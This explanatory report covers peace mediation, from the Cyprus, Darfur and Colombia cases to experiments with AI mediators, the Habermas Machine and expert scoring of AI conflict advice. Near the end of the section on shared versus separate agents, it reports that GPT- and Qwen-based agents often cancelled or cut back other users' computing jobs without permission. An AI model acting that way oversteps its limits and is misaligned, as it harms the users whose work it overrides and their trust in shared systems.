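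Papadopoulos called for a "resounding No" in a broadcast on 7 April, and the Yes campaign got going only in the last ten days. State television refused airtime to Alvaro de Soto, Annan's adviser on Cyprus, who had earlier mediated the El Salvador talks. In the north, the veteran leader Rauf Denktash opposed the plan, but the politician Mehmet Ali Talat and Turkey's government campaigned for it. Almost 300 Greek and Turkish Cypriots had helped work out the technical details, including 131 laws and cooperation agreements. But Annan, who was explaining the failure of his own plan and so was not a neutral judge of who was to blame, complained that some of the negotiators had done little to prepare their people for a compromise.

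### Darfur, 2006

In 2003 rebels took up arms in Darfur, a region of western Sudan. The government and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, responded by destroying villages on a huge scale. The African Union mediated peace talks in Abuja, Nigeria. *No Ownership, No Peace* (Nathan, 2006) explains why the talks produced a text that two of the three rebel groups refused to sign.

Foreign governments and international organisations kept setting deadlines. The warring parties ignored these, but the mediators had to take them seriously because they depended on the same governments for money. On 25 April 2006 the mediators presented an 86-page document in English and gave the parties five days to accept it. Most of the rebel negotiators preferred to work in Arabic, but the Arabic version was not ready until 28 April and contained significant mistranslations. The rebels asked for three weeks to study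 the terms. They got two 48-hour extensions, during which American, British and Nigerian leaders offered them guarantees and threatened sanctions.

The government signed on 5 May, along with Minni Minawi, who led one of the two factions of the Sudan Liberation Movement. Minawi had the largest rebel force, but his fighters came mainly from the Zaghawa, about 8 per cent of Darfur's population. The leader of the other faction, Abdel Wahid al Nur, drew his support mainly from the Fur, who made up between a quarter and a third of the population. He and a smaller group, the Justice and Equality Movement, refused to sign. Both wanted more political posts, a say in disarmament and better compensation for victims, according to PBS News Hour's *Deadline Passes in Darfur Without All Rebels Signing Peace Deal* (2006).

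The partial agreement made the conflict worse in some respects. The government and Minawi formed a military alliance and attacked communities that supported Abdel Wahid. The rebels split into smaller groups, and by September the government had launched a major offensive.

Jan Pronk, the United Nations envoy, considered the text an honest compromise, but he reported that displaced people in Darfur felt that outsiders had forced it on them. Nathan argues that leaders must shape a deal's painful compromises themselves to be able to defend them to their followers. In Abuja the mediators had written the compromises, so only they could defend them. Two days after the signing, six members of the mediation team published an open letter to the rebels who had refused to sign, suggesting that many of the rebels' suspicions arose because they had not had time to study the text.

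More time might not have been enough. Nathan, who worked on the mediation team until mid-March 2006, concedes that the parties hardly negotiated with each other, so the talks might have dragged on without result. Alex de Waal, another adviser to the mediators, said during the talks that the draft was the best the rebels would ever get (PBS News Hour, 2006). He later wrote, in African Arguments' *War in Darfur and the Search for Peace*, that he had also believed the parties could bridge the gaps with a little more time. Even if no better draft was possible, five days gave the rebels little chance to find that out and no chance to explain it to people in Darfur.

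### Colombia, 2016

Colombia's government and the FARC negotiated for about four years before they signed an accord in September 2016. President Juan Manuel Santos then held a referendum on it, although the law did not require one. On 2 October, 50.2 per cent voted No, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of roughly 13 million. Fewer than four in ten eligible voters took part.

Former president Álvaro Uribe led the No campaign. Its main objections were that FARC commanders who confessed to serious crimes would avoid prison, and that the FARC's new party would get guaranteed seats in Congress. Some of the places that had suffered most in the war voted heavily in favour. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar killed dozens of civilians sheltering in a church in 2002, 96 per cent voted Yes.

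Voters in a referendum can't amend the terms, so after the No vote the government had to negotiate again at both of Putnam's tables. It consulted Uribe and other opponents, then renegotiated with the FARC in about six weeks. The revised accord required the FARC to declare its assets and use them to compensate victims. It also specified how the special tribunal would restrict the movements of convicted commanders and removed foreign judges from the tribunal. But the guaranteed seats stayed, and commanders who confessed would still avoid prison. Santos submitted the new text to Congress instead of the voters. Congress approved it at the end of November with no votes against, because Uribe's party refused to take part.

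The revised accord has survived, with mixed results. The FARC handed its weapons to the United Nations in 2017, and more than 13,000 of its members entered the peace process. By late 2023 the parties had fully carried out about a third of the provisions, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, which monitors the accord. More than 400 former fighters have been murdered since the signing. Iván Márquez, the FARC's former chief negotiator, announced a return to war in 2019. In September 2025 the special tribunal issued its first sentences against former FARC leaders, ordering seven of them to do eight years of reparation work under restrictions on their freedom.

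It is unclear how much the referendum contributed to these problems. The result gave opponents a lasting argument that the government had overridden the voters. Iván Duque, who became president in 2018, came from Uribe's party, and research summarised in E-International Relations suggests that new leaders tend to help an agreement along if they come from the same governing coalition and to obstruct it if they don't. But armed groups also moved into areas that the FARC had left, which might have happened whatever the voters decided.

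### Civil society and women in peace talks

Some mediators try to build support by involving civil society, such as religious bodies, human rights groups and women's organisations. Nilsson studied 83 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those involving civil society had a 64 per cent lower risk of collapse, according to E-International Relations.

Suppose an agreement without civil society has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year. A 64 per cent lower risk would be 3.6 per cent a year. Over five years, 59 per cent of agreements without civil society would survive, compared with 83 per cent of those with it.

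Kane points out that Nilsson counted civil society as included if it took part in the talks or if the agreement gave it a role in carrying out the terms. A mediator therefore can't tell from Nilsson's result which of the two matters.

Jana Krause and colleagues examined 82 agreements signed since the Cold War and found that peace lasted longer when women were among the signatories. The agreements women signed contained more political reforms, and the parties carried out more of them. Krause's team attributes this to links between the women in the negotiations and women's groups outside them, which could push locally for the agreements to be carried out. The comparison depends on a small number of cases, because women signed only 13 of 130 agreements between 1990 and 2014.

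As with equal terms, inclusion may be easier in conflicts that are already close to a solution. Leaders who feel secure and really want peace have less reason to keep civil society out, and their agreements might have lasted anyway. The case studies by Krause and colleagues plausibly explain how inclusion could help, but they don't rule out this alternative explanation.

Whom the negotiators include also matters. Colombia's negotiators met five delegations of victims and set up a subcommission on gender, but still lost the referendum. Uribe's supporters were not represented in the talks, and some opponents used the accord's language on gender to campaign against it. Groups that already favour a settlement can improve the text and help carry it out, but they may have little influence over people who oppose it.

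### What makes a party able to deliver

A mediator also has to judge whether the people at the table can keep their promises. Bloom and Dicker (2023), in *Party Viability Factors in Peace Negotiations*, reviewed more than 200 works for the United States Institute of Peace and found little on this question. They therefore relied mainly on interviews and case studies, from which they identified five qualities:

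- Authority: the party can negotiate, commit itself and get the terms carried out.
- Legitimacy: the people it claims to represent accept it as their representative.
- Capacity: it has negotiating skills, a stable organisation, and aims that are clear but flexible.
- Necessity: the conflict can't end without its agreement.
- Confidence: the other parties believe that it can deliver.

A party can have more or less of each quality, and may gain or lose it during the talks. Bloom and Dicker found no successful party that lacked authority or confidence. The other three qualities seem less essential. For instance, Bloom and Dicker think Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad was a viable negotiating party even though it lacked legitimacy.

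Signatories, even governments, may be unable to carry out what they agreed to. In the late 1990s, Sri Lanka's government agreed on constitutional changes with most of the Tamil parties but could not get the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. In the Central African Republic, many of the signatories of a peace agreement had no authority over the leaders and fighters of their own groups, who then abandoned the agreement.

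The parties can also underestimate a rival. Yemen's Houthi movement rejected the outcome of a national dialogue that began in 2013. The other participants went ahead because they thought they didn't need the Houthis' consent. Within a year the Houthis had seized the capital and driven out the president.

These examples show what to look for, but not how well the five qualities predict success. Bloom and Dicker admit that many of their interviewees judged a party's authority in hindsight, by whether it had carried out the agreement. Before the signing, a mediator needs other evidence, such as whether a group's fighters obeyed an earlier ceasefire or whether it released prisoners as promised.

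### Agreements won through pressure

A mediator with money or military power can get a reluctant party to sign. In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), the political scientist Kyle Beardsley studied how long peace lasted after international crises. Mediation greatly reduced the risk of a new crisis at first, but the benefit faded, and in the long run mediation could leave peace more fragile, especially when the mediator had used heavy leverage.

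Beardsley argues that outside pressure creates reasons for peace that don't last. Suppose fighting on is worth 65 points to A, so it refuses the equal deal, which is worth 61.8. A powerful mediator threatens sanctions that would lower the value of fighting by 10 points, to 55, and A signs. Three years later the mediator's government changes and drops the threat. Fighting is worth 65 again, so A gains 3.2 points by breaking the deal. Mediators can also interfere with the parties' own bargaining, so each side knows less about what the other will accept once the mediator has gone.

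*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), an earlier study by Beardsley and three colleagues, compared the three mediator roles that Zartman and Touval described. Manipulation, in which the mediator applies pressure, did most to produce formal agreements, but mediators who mainly helped the parties communicate did most to reduce tension in the longer term.

Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch argued for a different explanation in 2006. Mediators tend to get the hardest disputes, they said, so their settlements would often be short-lived even if the mediation helped. Powerful mediators may get the hardest disputes of all. Lindsay Reid's *Finding a Peace that Lasts* (2017) found that in civil wars, leverage based on money and military power helped secure agreements in the short term, while leverage based on a mediator's knowledge of the conflict and ties to the parties was associated with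 more durable peace.

Pressure may also do less harm if the mediator stays involved. The United States pushed hard for the 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel, then gave both countries large amounts of aid for decades. The treaty has survived several wars in the region and the assassination of the Egyptian president who signed it. Kertcher and Lutmar argue that Israel's treaties with Egypt and Jordan have lasted because of the interests of the countries' elites, backed by strong domestic institutions, and because of the mediator's involvement and guarantees. These were treaties between states, so the same may not hold for civil wars.

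Pressure can still be worth using despite Beardsley's finding, because a few years of peace can save many lives and the parties can use the time to make war less attractive. But a mediator who relies on threats or aid should consider how long they will last and try to get the hardest steps done before they end.

### Mediated settlements and court judgments

Civil disputes offer a more direct test of whether consent improves compliance, because courts handle many similar cases. In *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (1981), Craig McEwen and Richard Maiman compared claims settled with a mediator's help with claims decided by a judge. They reported that defendants paid in full in 71 per cent of the mediated cases and 34 per cent of the judged ones. They argued that people feel more obliged to keep a promise they made than to obey an order.

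The psychologist Neil Vidmar replied that the cases differed from the start. Defendants who admit owing part of the money are more likely than those who deny owing anything to reach a compromise instead of going before a judge, and more likely to pay afterwards. Vidmar's study of a small claims court in Ontario suggested that admitted liability explained much of what McEwen and Maiman had credited to mediation. McEwen and Maiman reanalysed their data and maintained that mediation still made a difference.

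None of these studies randomly assigned disputants to a settlement or a judgment, and people who settle are by definition people who were able to agree. Mediated agreements also often set terms the defendant could manage, such as payment in instalments, so better terms may explain part of the difference. The studies support letting parties shape their own obligations, as Nathan recommends, but they can't show how much this would help after a war. Defendants in Maine usually promised a modest sum of money and faced no danger if the other side cheated.

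## What experiments with AI mediators have found

In experiments, AI systems have often proposed better terms than people did, and have drafted statements that more people endorsed. None of the main studies has shown that an AI mediator makes people more likely to settle a dispute. The studies differ in almost every respect, and in some of them the AI was not a mediator.

| Task | Who took part | AI models | Comparison | At stake |
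|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a quarrel over an online purchase | 164 people as sellers, an AI as the buyer | GPT-5 as mediator, GPT-4o as buyer | A novice human mediator, or none | A bonus of up to $3 |
| Trade chips in groups of three | 243 people | Gemini 2.5 Flash as adviser, coach or delegate | Earlier groups without AI | A bonus averaging $4.50 |
| Agree on statements about political questions | 5,734 people | Two specially trained versions of Chinchilla | Statements by human mediators | No decision depended on it |
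| Agree on joint Israeli-Palestinian statements | About 120 peacebuilders | GPT-4 | None | A real war, but the statements bound nobody |
| Share budgets, calendars and bookings | AI agents only | Five models from 2026 | One agent for everyone, or one each | Nothing |

None of these studies checked later whether people kept their agreements. Most also used models that are now well behind the best, so a weak result doesn't show what an AI mediator could do today.

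### AI mediators in live disputes

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch used a made-up dispute about a basketball jersey. The buyer says the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologises.

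In every negotiation, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. The sellers divided 100 points among the issues, as in Adjusted Winner, and earned a larger bonus if they got what they had said they wanted. If either side walked away, nobody got a bonus.

The human mediators were 50 people recruited online, who read almost the same instructions as the AI and earned more if the deal created more joint value. Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had distributed their points. For the AI mediator, a smaller version of GPT-5 read each new message and rated how much the dispute needed help, from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the full model wrote to both sides.

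Mediators could step in after every message from the buyer or seller. The AI suggested a trade between issues at 38 per cent of these opportunities, and the novices at 7 per cent. The AI's suggestions were also more specific. For example, one novice told both sides that they would have to make some compromises, while the AI proposed that the buyer return the jersey and pay for shipping in exchange for a full refund.

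The two sides could gain a lot from trading. On average, sellers put 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's bad review removed. The AI buyer had 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up. If the seller gives a refund and the buyer removes the review, the two sides get a combined 87 points from these issues, compared with 53 if there is no refund and the review stays.

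Hale and Gratch measured how much room each dispute left for such trades with the formula

*IP* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two sides' lists of points. The top of the fraction multiplies the two sides' points on each issue and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, each of which is the square root of the sum of its squared points. *IP* is 0 if both sides distribute their points identically and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. In the four-issue example, it is 1 − 2,550/3,074, or 0.17.

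The more room there was for trades, the better disputants did with the AI mediator compared with the human ones. The pattern in the two sides' combined points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 18). The pattern was significant for sellers' points but not for buyers'. The combined score counts a walk-away as zero for both sides, so it mixes how good the agreements were with how often the two sides reached one.

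The AI mediator did not clearly make agreement more likely:

| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are consistent with a mediator lowering the walk-away rate by as much as about 25 percentage points, or raising it by as much as about 11, compared with no mediator. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take roughly 800 disputes in each group.

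The AI buyer makes the walk-away rates harder to interpret. When two people role-play the same dispute, they fail to agree only about one time in five. Hale and Gratch used GPT-4o as the buyer because many human buyers don't get angry, which would leave a mediator little to do. But GPT-4o could also walk away, and it did so in the one failed dispute they print. The rates therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's tendency to walk away, not just how people responded to a mediator.

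The evidence that the AI calmed people down is somewhat stronger. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, but did not fall significantly around the human mediators' messages. The ratings are rough, because they correlated moderately with human readers' ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), and the negative score combines all three.

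Two earlier studies had made AI mediation look more effective. In the first, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 106 observers compared how GPT-4 and a novice would each have intervened in a past dispute, without being told which was which. They preferred GPT-4's version by 71 to 35. But observers can only guess whether a message would have worked, and the later experiment with a live mediator found no clear gain in agreements.

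In the second study, novices mediated 98 disputes between two people, and the researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. In the half where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11 per cent of disputes ended without agreement, compared with 29 per cent in the other half. The model's good judgement could explain this difference, but so could the calmness of some disputes. A calm dispute usually ends in agreement anyway, and it gives neither the novice nor the model a reason to step in, so their timing matches.

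The researchers in the jersey experiment also told both kinds of mediator what each side wanted, an advantage that real mediators lack. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested whether an AI could find this out by talking to people before a negotiation. Its system inferred their preferences more accurately than human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. People's self-reported trust and confidence rose about as much after preparing with the AI as after preparing with a human. If this also works in more serious disputes, an AI could at least help a mediator find trades worth proposing, although parties to a war have more reason than volunteers to hide their preferences.

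### What people do with an AI's proposals

A mediator can only propose terms, so its ideas are useful only if the parties adopt them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people adopt an AI's ideas, but each AI in the study assisted one player instead of mediating for them all.

The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each group played three games, with a different kind of optional AI help in each:

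- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three used the same model. The measure of success was the group's total gain from trading, as a share of the largest possible gain. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent.

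| Help available | Change in the group's gain | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The other 21 per cent of players wanted no AI help. Only the delegate produced a noticeable improvement, and even that is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to have AI or not.

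In games with an AI adviser, accepted trades that began with the AI's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone. The difference was smaller and not significant when the AI was a coach or a delegate.

But players often didn't use the AI's ideas. They asked the adviser for help with only 55 per cent of their proposals, and they changed 29 per cent of the proposals it gave them, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only 30 per cent of those who consulted the coach about an offer then changed it. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time after hearing from the coach.

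Zhu and colleagues conclude that people filter out much of the value in an AI's proposals, and that the delegate did best because it bypassed this filter. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Players with a delegate used it for 48 per cent of their proposals, less often than players with an adviser used theirs. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as numerous and as valuable with an adviser (158 trades, average gain 3.20) as with a delegate (160 trades, 3.29). The gain differed more for trades that players devised alone, at 3.11 in games with a delegate and 2.68 in games with an adviser.

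One possible reason is that the delegates' good offers led the other players to make better offers too. Another is that skilled players were more willing to use an adviser than to hand over control, so they played for themselves in the delegate games. Zhu's team accepts that the second reason may explain at least part of the effect. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to study advice but didn't hamper the delegate. A faster model might make an adviser more useful.

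The delegates did not appear to exploit other people. In games with a delegate, players who made all their own proposals gained slightly more on average than those who used the delegate. Players did not know which proposals came from an AI, so the results do not reflect the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found for bargainers labelled as AI.

The filter may also protect trust, which the game didn't measure. People who trade without AI tend to make small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. These swaps look fair but leave gains unused, like splitting every issue in half in the four-issue example. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that even swaps can show that a person is trustworthy. This matters little to strangers who play three short games, but it matters to parties who have to live with each other after a settlement.

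### The Habermas Machine

The best-known deliberation assistant is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how discussion leads to mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
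2. A language model uses these opinions to write a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election. It shows the group the winner, or the top few candidates to choose from.
5. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to produce a revised version in the same way.

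How the system counts votes affects which statement wins. Suppose five people are discussing the voting age, and there are three candidate statements. X would lower the age for all elections, Y would lower it for local elections only, and Z would leave it at 18. The second model predicts that two people would rank them X, Y, Z, two would rank them Z, Y, X, and one would rank them Y, X, Z. If only first choices counted, X and Z would tie and Y would come last. But Y would beat both X and Z head to head, by three votes to two each time. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which always chooses the candidate that would beat each of the others head to head, if there is one, so Y wins.

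When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election did more than any other part to win people's endorsement. A human mediator does something similar by privately sounding out each side before proposing a draft, but an AI can do it with dozens of drafts in seconds.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reported the original experiments, in which participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. People chose the AI's statement in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The human mediators were people playing the role, and they needed several minutes for each statement.

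Groups were also less divided after using the Habermas Machine, but not after discussions without a mediator. The main results held up in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

The system's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share. In a peace process, this could reassure a small community, but a larger one might object.

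Tessler and several of the other researchers later reassessed the system, in a paper they first presented in 2025. They still think it could make public deliberation faster and include far more people, but they list several unsolved problems:

- The system assumes that people state their opinions honestly. Someone who learned how it works could exaggerate to pull the group's statement in their direction.
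- It is fair only if it predicts everyone's preferences equally well, and language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English or another language.
- The members never talk to each other, so they may not build the trust they need to carry out what they have endorsed.
- In large groups, a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the resulting ten clusters. People could check the statement at each level, which they couldn't do if a model summarised a thousand opinions at once. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it.

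The researchers also ask whether people would take part in good faith if something important depended on the result. This question matters most for peace talks, because the original participants had nothing to lose by endorsing a statement. The researchers mention that the method could possibly help countries negotiate the text of a document, though they consider this use more speculative, and suggest that existing methods might still have to settle the details of high-stakes agreements.

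The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, an early language model. After extra training for the task, Chinchilla predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time. Today's models may not need such training, so the 56 per cent figure is an early result rather than an upper limit.

### Joint statements by Israelis and Palestinians

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues applied a related method to a real conflict. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding organisations. They first held separate online dialogues with Jewish Israelis, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians in Gaza or the West Bank. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue.

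The participants anonymously wrote answers to questions and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. GPT-4 then combined the answers with the broadest support into a short list of statements, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the wording. Finally, everyone voted on the list, and this round included no estimated votes.

To find answers with support on every side, the researchers relied mainly on a measure called max-min agreement. Let *a*(*s*, *G*) be the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. The statement's score is

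*a*min(*s*) = min *a*(*s*, *G*) over all groups *G*

which is the level of agreement in the group that likes it least. The best statement is the one with the highest such minimum.

Suppose the three groups have 60, 20 and 40 members. One statement has 57, 18 and 16 supporters in those groups, and another has 45, 15 and 28. The first has more supporters overall (91 against 88), but only 40 per cent of the third group supports it, so its score is 40 per cent. The second scores 70 per cent and ranks higher. A large group therefore can't outvote a small one. This mattered because the researchers expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn anyone away.

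A max-min score also depends on how the groups are defined. If the researchers had counted Palestinian citizens of Israel as part of a larger group, a statement that most Palestinian citizens opposed could still have scored well. A second measure was adapted from the system that the social network X uses to choose fact-checking notes. It used the votes to identify the main division among participants and the statements that people on both sides supported.

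In the final vote, every published statement had at least 84 per cent support on each side. These were some of them:

| Statement | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
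| Demand an end to the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

This was an achievement at a time when many people doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. The separate dialogues also helped clear up a misunderstanding. Israeli Jews had said that they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Others worried that this would rule out discussing its causes. Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and others who reviewed the results agreed that it was unacceptable to call the attack morally right but acceptable to explain why it happened.

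The AI mainly saved time. Konya and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 shortened the drafting process to a few hours, when it can otherwise take months. It also helped people take part in Hebrew, Arabic or English. In small tests before the separate dialogues, native speakers always preferred the Hebrew or Arabic statements that GPT-4 wrote from instructions in the same language. This suggests that a mediator working across languages shouldn't rely on English instructions.

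The result is limited mainly by who took part. The participants had chosen to join and already worked for peace, so 84 per cent support among them is not an estimate of support among Israelis or Palestinians. The dialogue did not include governments, armed groups or opponents of compromise, who could block or wreck a settlement. The researchers were clear about this and did not present the votes as public opinion.

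The project also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the participants would have endorsed similar statements without AI. It published only the joint statements intended for outside audiences, so the results don't show how often the process failed to find common ground on other subjects.

Agreement is also a flawed measure because, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge, vague statements attract it more easily than specific ones. A right to self-determination for both peoples is compatible with many borders, and people who endorse it might reject every specific map. The researchers propose combining a measure of how concrete a statement is with its level of agreement.

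### One AI for everyone or one for each party

Two sides in a dispute could each use their own AI agent or share one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They ran each scenario both with a single agent, called a coordinator, acting for all the users and with a separate agent for each user. The separate agents could message each other. No people took part, so the agents worked from written requests.

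The coordinator did better in all four types of scenario. These are the average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a shared project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with patients' details arriving over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

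In the fourth type, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as to get only a side dish. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for several reasons. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large groups never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted fell from 82 per cent in groups of four to 25 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid without having seen it.

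Separate agents need not have these problems. When the researchers reran failed bookings and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 met the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the bookings without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70 to 95 per cent across all the scenarios, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

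A coordinator can decide who gets what, and no user can refuse, so it is more like binding arbitration than mediation. Paliskara and colleagues came closer to mediation when they added an extra agent, called a team lead, to the computing scenarios for the Claude models. The lead had no jobs of its own. Groups of every size did better on average with a lead than without one, even in runs where the lead could only advise the others. In groups of four and eight, leads that were also told to rank the jobs by value did better than the coordinator.

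This is encouraging for AI mediators that serve parties represented by their own AI agents. But the agents in these scenarios had little reason to resist good advice. Although their goals differed, they had no outside option to protect, no history of violence, and no followers to answer to.

The computing scores also measured only the group's total value. In one scenario, the users' jobs needed nearly three times the available budget, so even the best plan left much of the work undone. Agents built on GPT or Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and runs where this happened usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario where it didn't. A person whose work another agent had cancelled might not think the result was better, and might refuse to share the budget again.

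## How AI advice on real conflicts is used and scored

Diplomats, mediators and peace groups already use AI on real conflicts, mostly to prepare for talks. Researchers have scored the advice in several ways, but hardly any of the scores depend on whether real parties would accept it.

### Who uses AI, and for what

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Vladimir Putin, told a conference in Moscow that AI is useful for preparing negotiations. *Artificial intelligence helps formulate the Russian position in diplomatic negotiations* (2026), from the Russian agency APN, quotes him as saying that one can ask a model to draft a diplomatic agreement, then ask how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and address its concerns. *Putin's negotiator Dmitriev says he consults AI about the peace agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, reports that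 he analyses drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine this way, although the quoted remarks do not mention Ukraine.

This is advice to one side rather than mediation, and improving it does not necessarily bring a settlement closer. In the four-issue example, suppose fighting is worth 60 points to A and 40 to B. The best deal A's adviser could get gives A 82.2 points and B 40, which leaves B no better off than if it fought. B's adviser would aim for a deal that gives B 63.3 points and A 60. At most one adviser can succeed, and if both sides hold out, there is no deal.

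APN couldn't tell whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, because he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American model. A negotiator who pastes a confidential draft into a foreign company's system risks exposing the draft.

The United Nations has used AI to consult hundreds of people at once. In June 2020 its envoy for Yemen held an online consultation with more than 500 Yemenis, and its mission in Libya later held similar dialogues with about 1,000 people at a time. Participants wrote answers and voted on each other's, much as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders later did.

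People in conflict zones also ask chatbots for advice directly. Local peacemakers increasingly do so, according to *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an international organisation that works on negotiation and political transitions.

Mediators of lawsuits mostly use AI before the parties meet. *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026), a survey of mediators' experiences from Santa Clara University's law school, reports that they used it to summarise each side's statement, prepare timelines and chart the differences between positions. They used it less during the mediation itself, where one use was checking the tone of a message.

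A workshop that Atalan and colleagues held with mediators and technology experts suggests a similar division of labour in peace talks. The mediators said their greatest difficulties were the number of actors in a conflict and the scattered information about them. AI could help by bringing that information together, but the participants worried about confidentiality and about models misrepresenting what a party had said. Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios, and developing evaluations specifically for mediation. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, from their institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses AI and data on past peace negotiations to explore possible settlements in Ukraine.

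### What each kind of score measures

Researchers have scored AI advice on disputes in four main ways. None of them covers ratification, implementation or durability.

| Method | What it measures | Nearest stage of a peace process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Whether the advice follows good professional practice | Preparation, before talks open |
| AI judge | Whether a message fits a list of principles | Conversation once talks have opened |
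| Simulated parties | Whether AI agents accept the terms | Leaders sign |
| Match with past settlements | Whether a model proposes what real parties agreed to | Leaders sign, but only in disputes that settled |

### Expert rubrics

In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) tested free versions of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three scenarios from IFIT's work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the 18 answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

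The rubric has ten dimensions, drawn from basic standards of conflict resolution work. They include whether the model tries to establish the context of the conflict, whether it tries to find out the user's goals, and whether it deals with risks and contingencies. On each dimension, IFIT gave 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no", so an answer could score anything from −50 to 100. The pass mark was 50, equivalent to a "yes" on every dimension.

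An answer could pass even if it ignored the user's goals and proposed something dangerous without a warning, because six strong yeses, two noes and two strong noes also add up to 50.

No model passed in 2025. When IFIT repeated the test in 2026 with the same scenarios, most scores rose, but again none reached 50.

| Model | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
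| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
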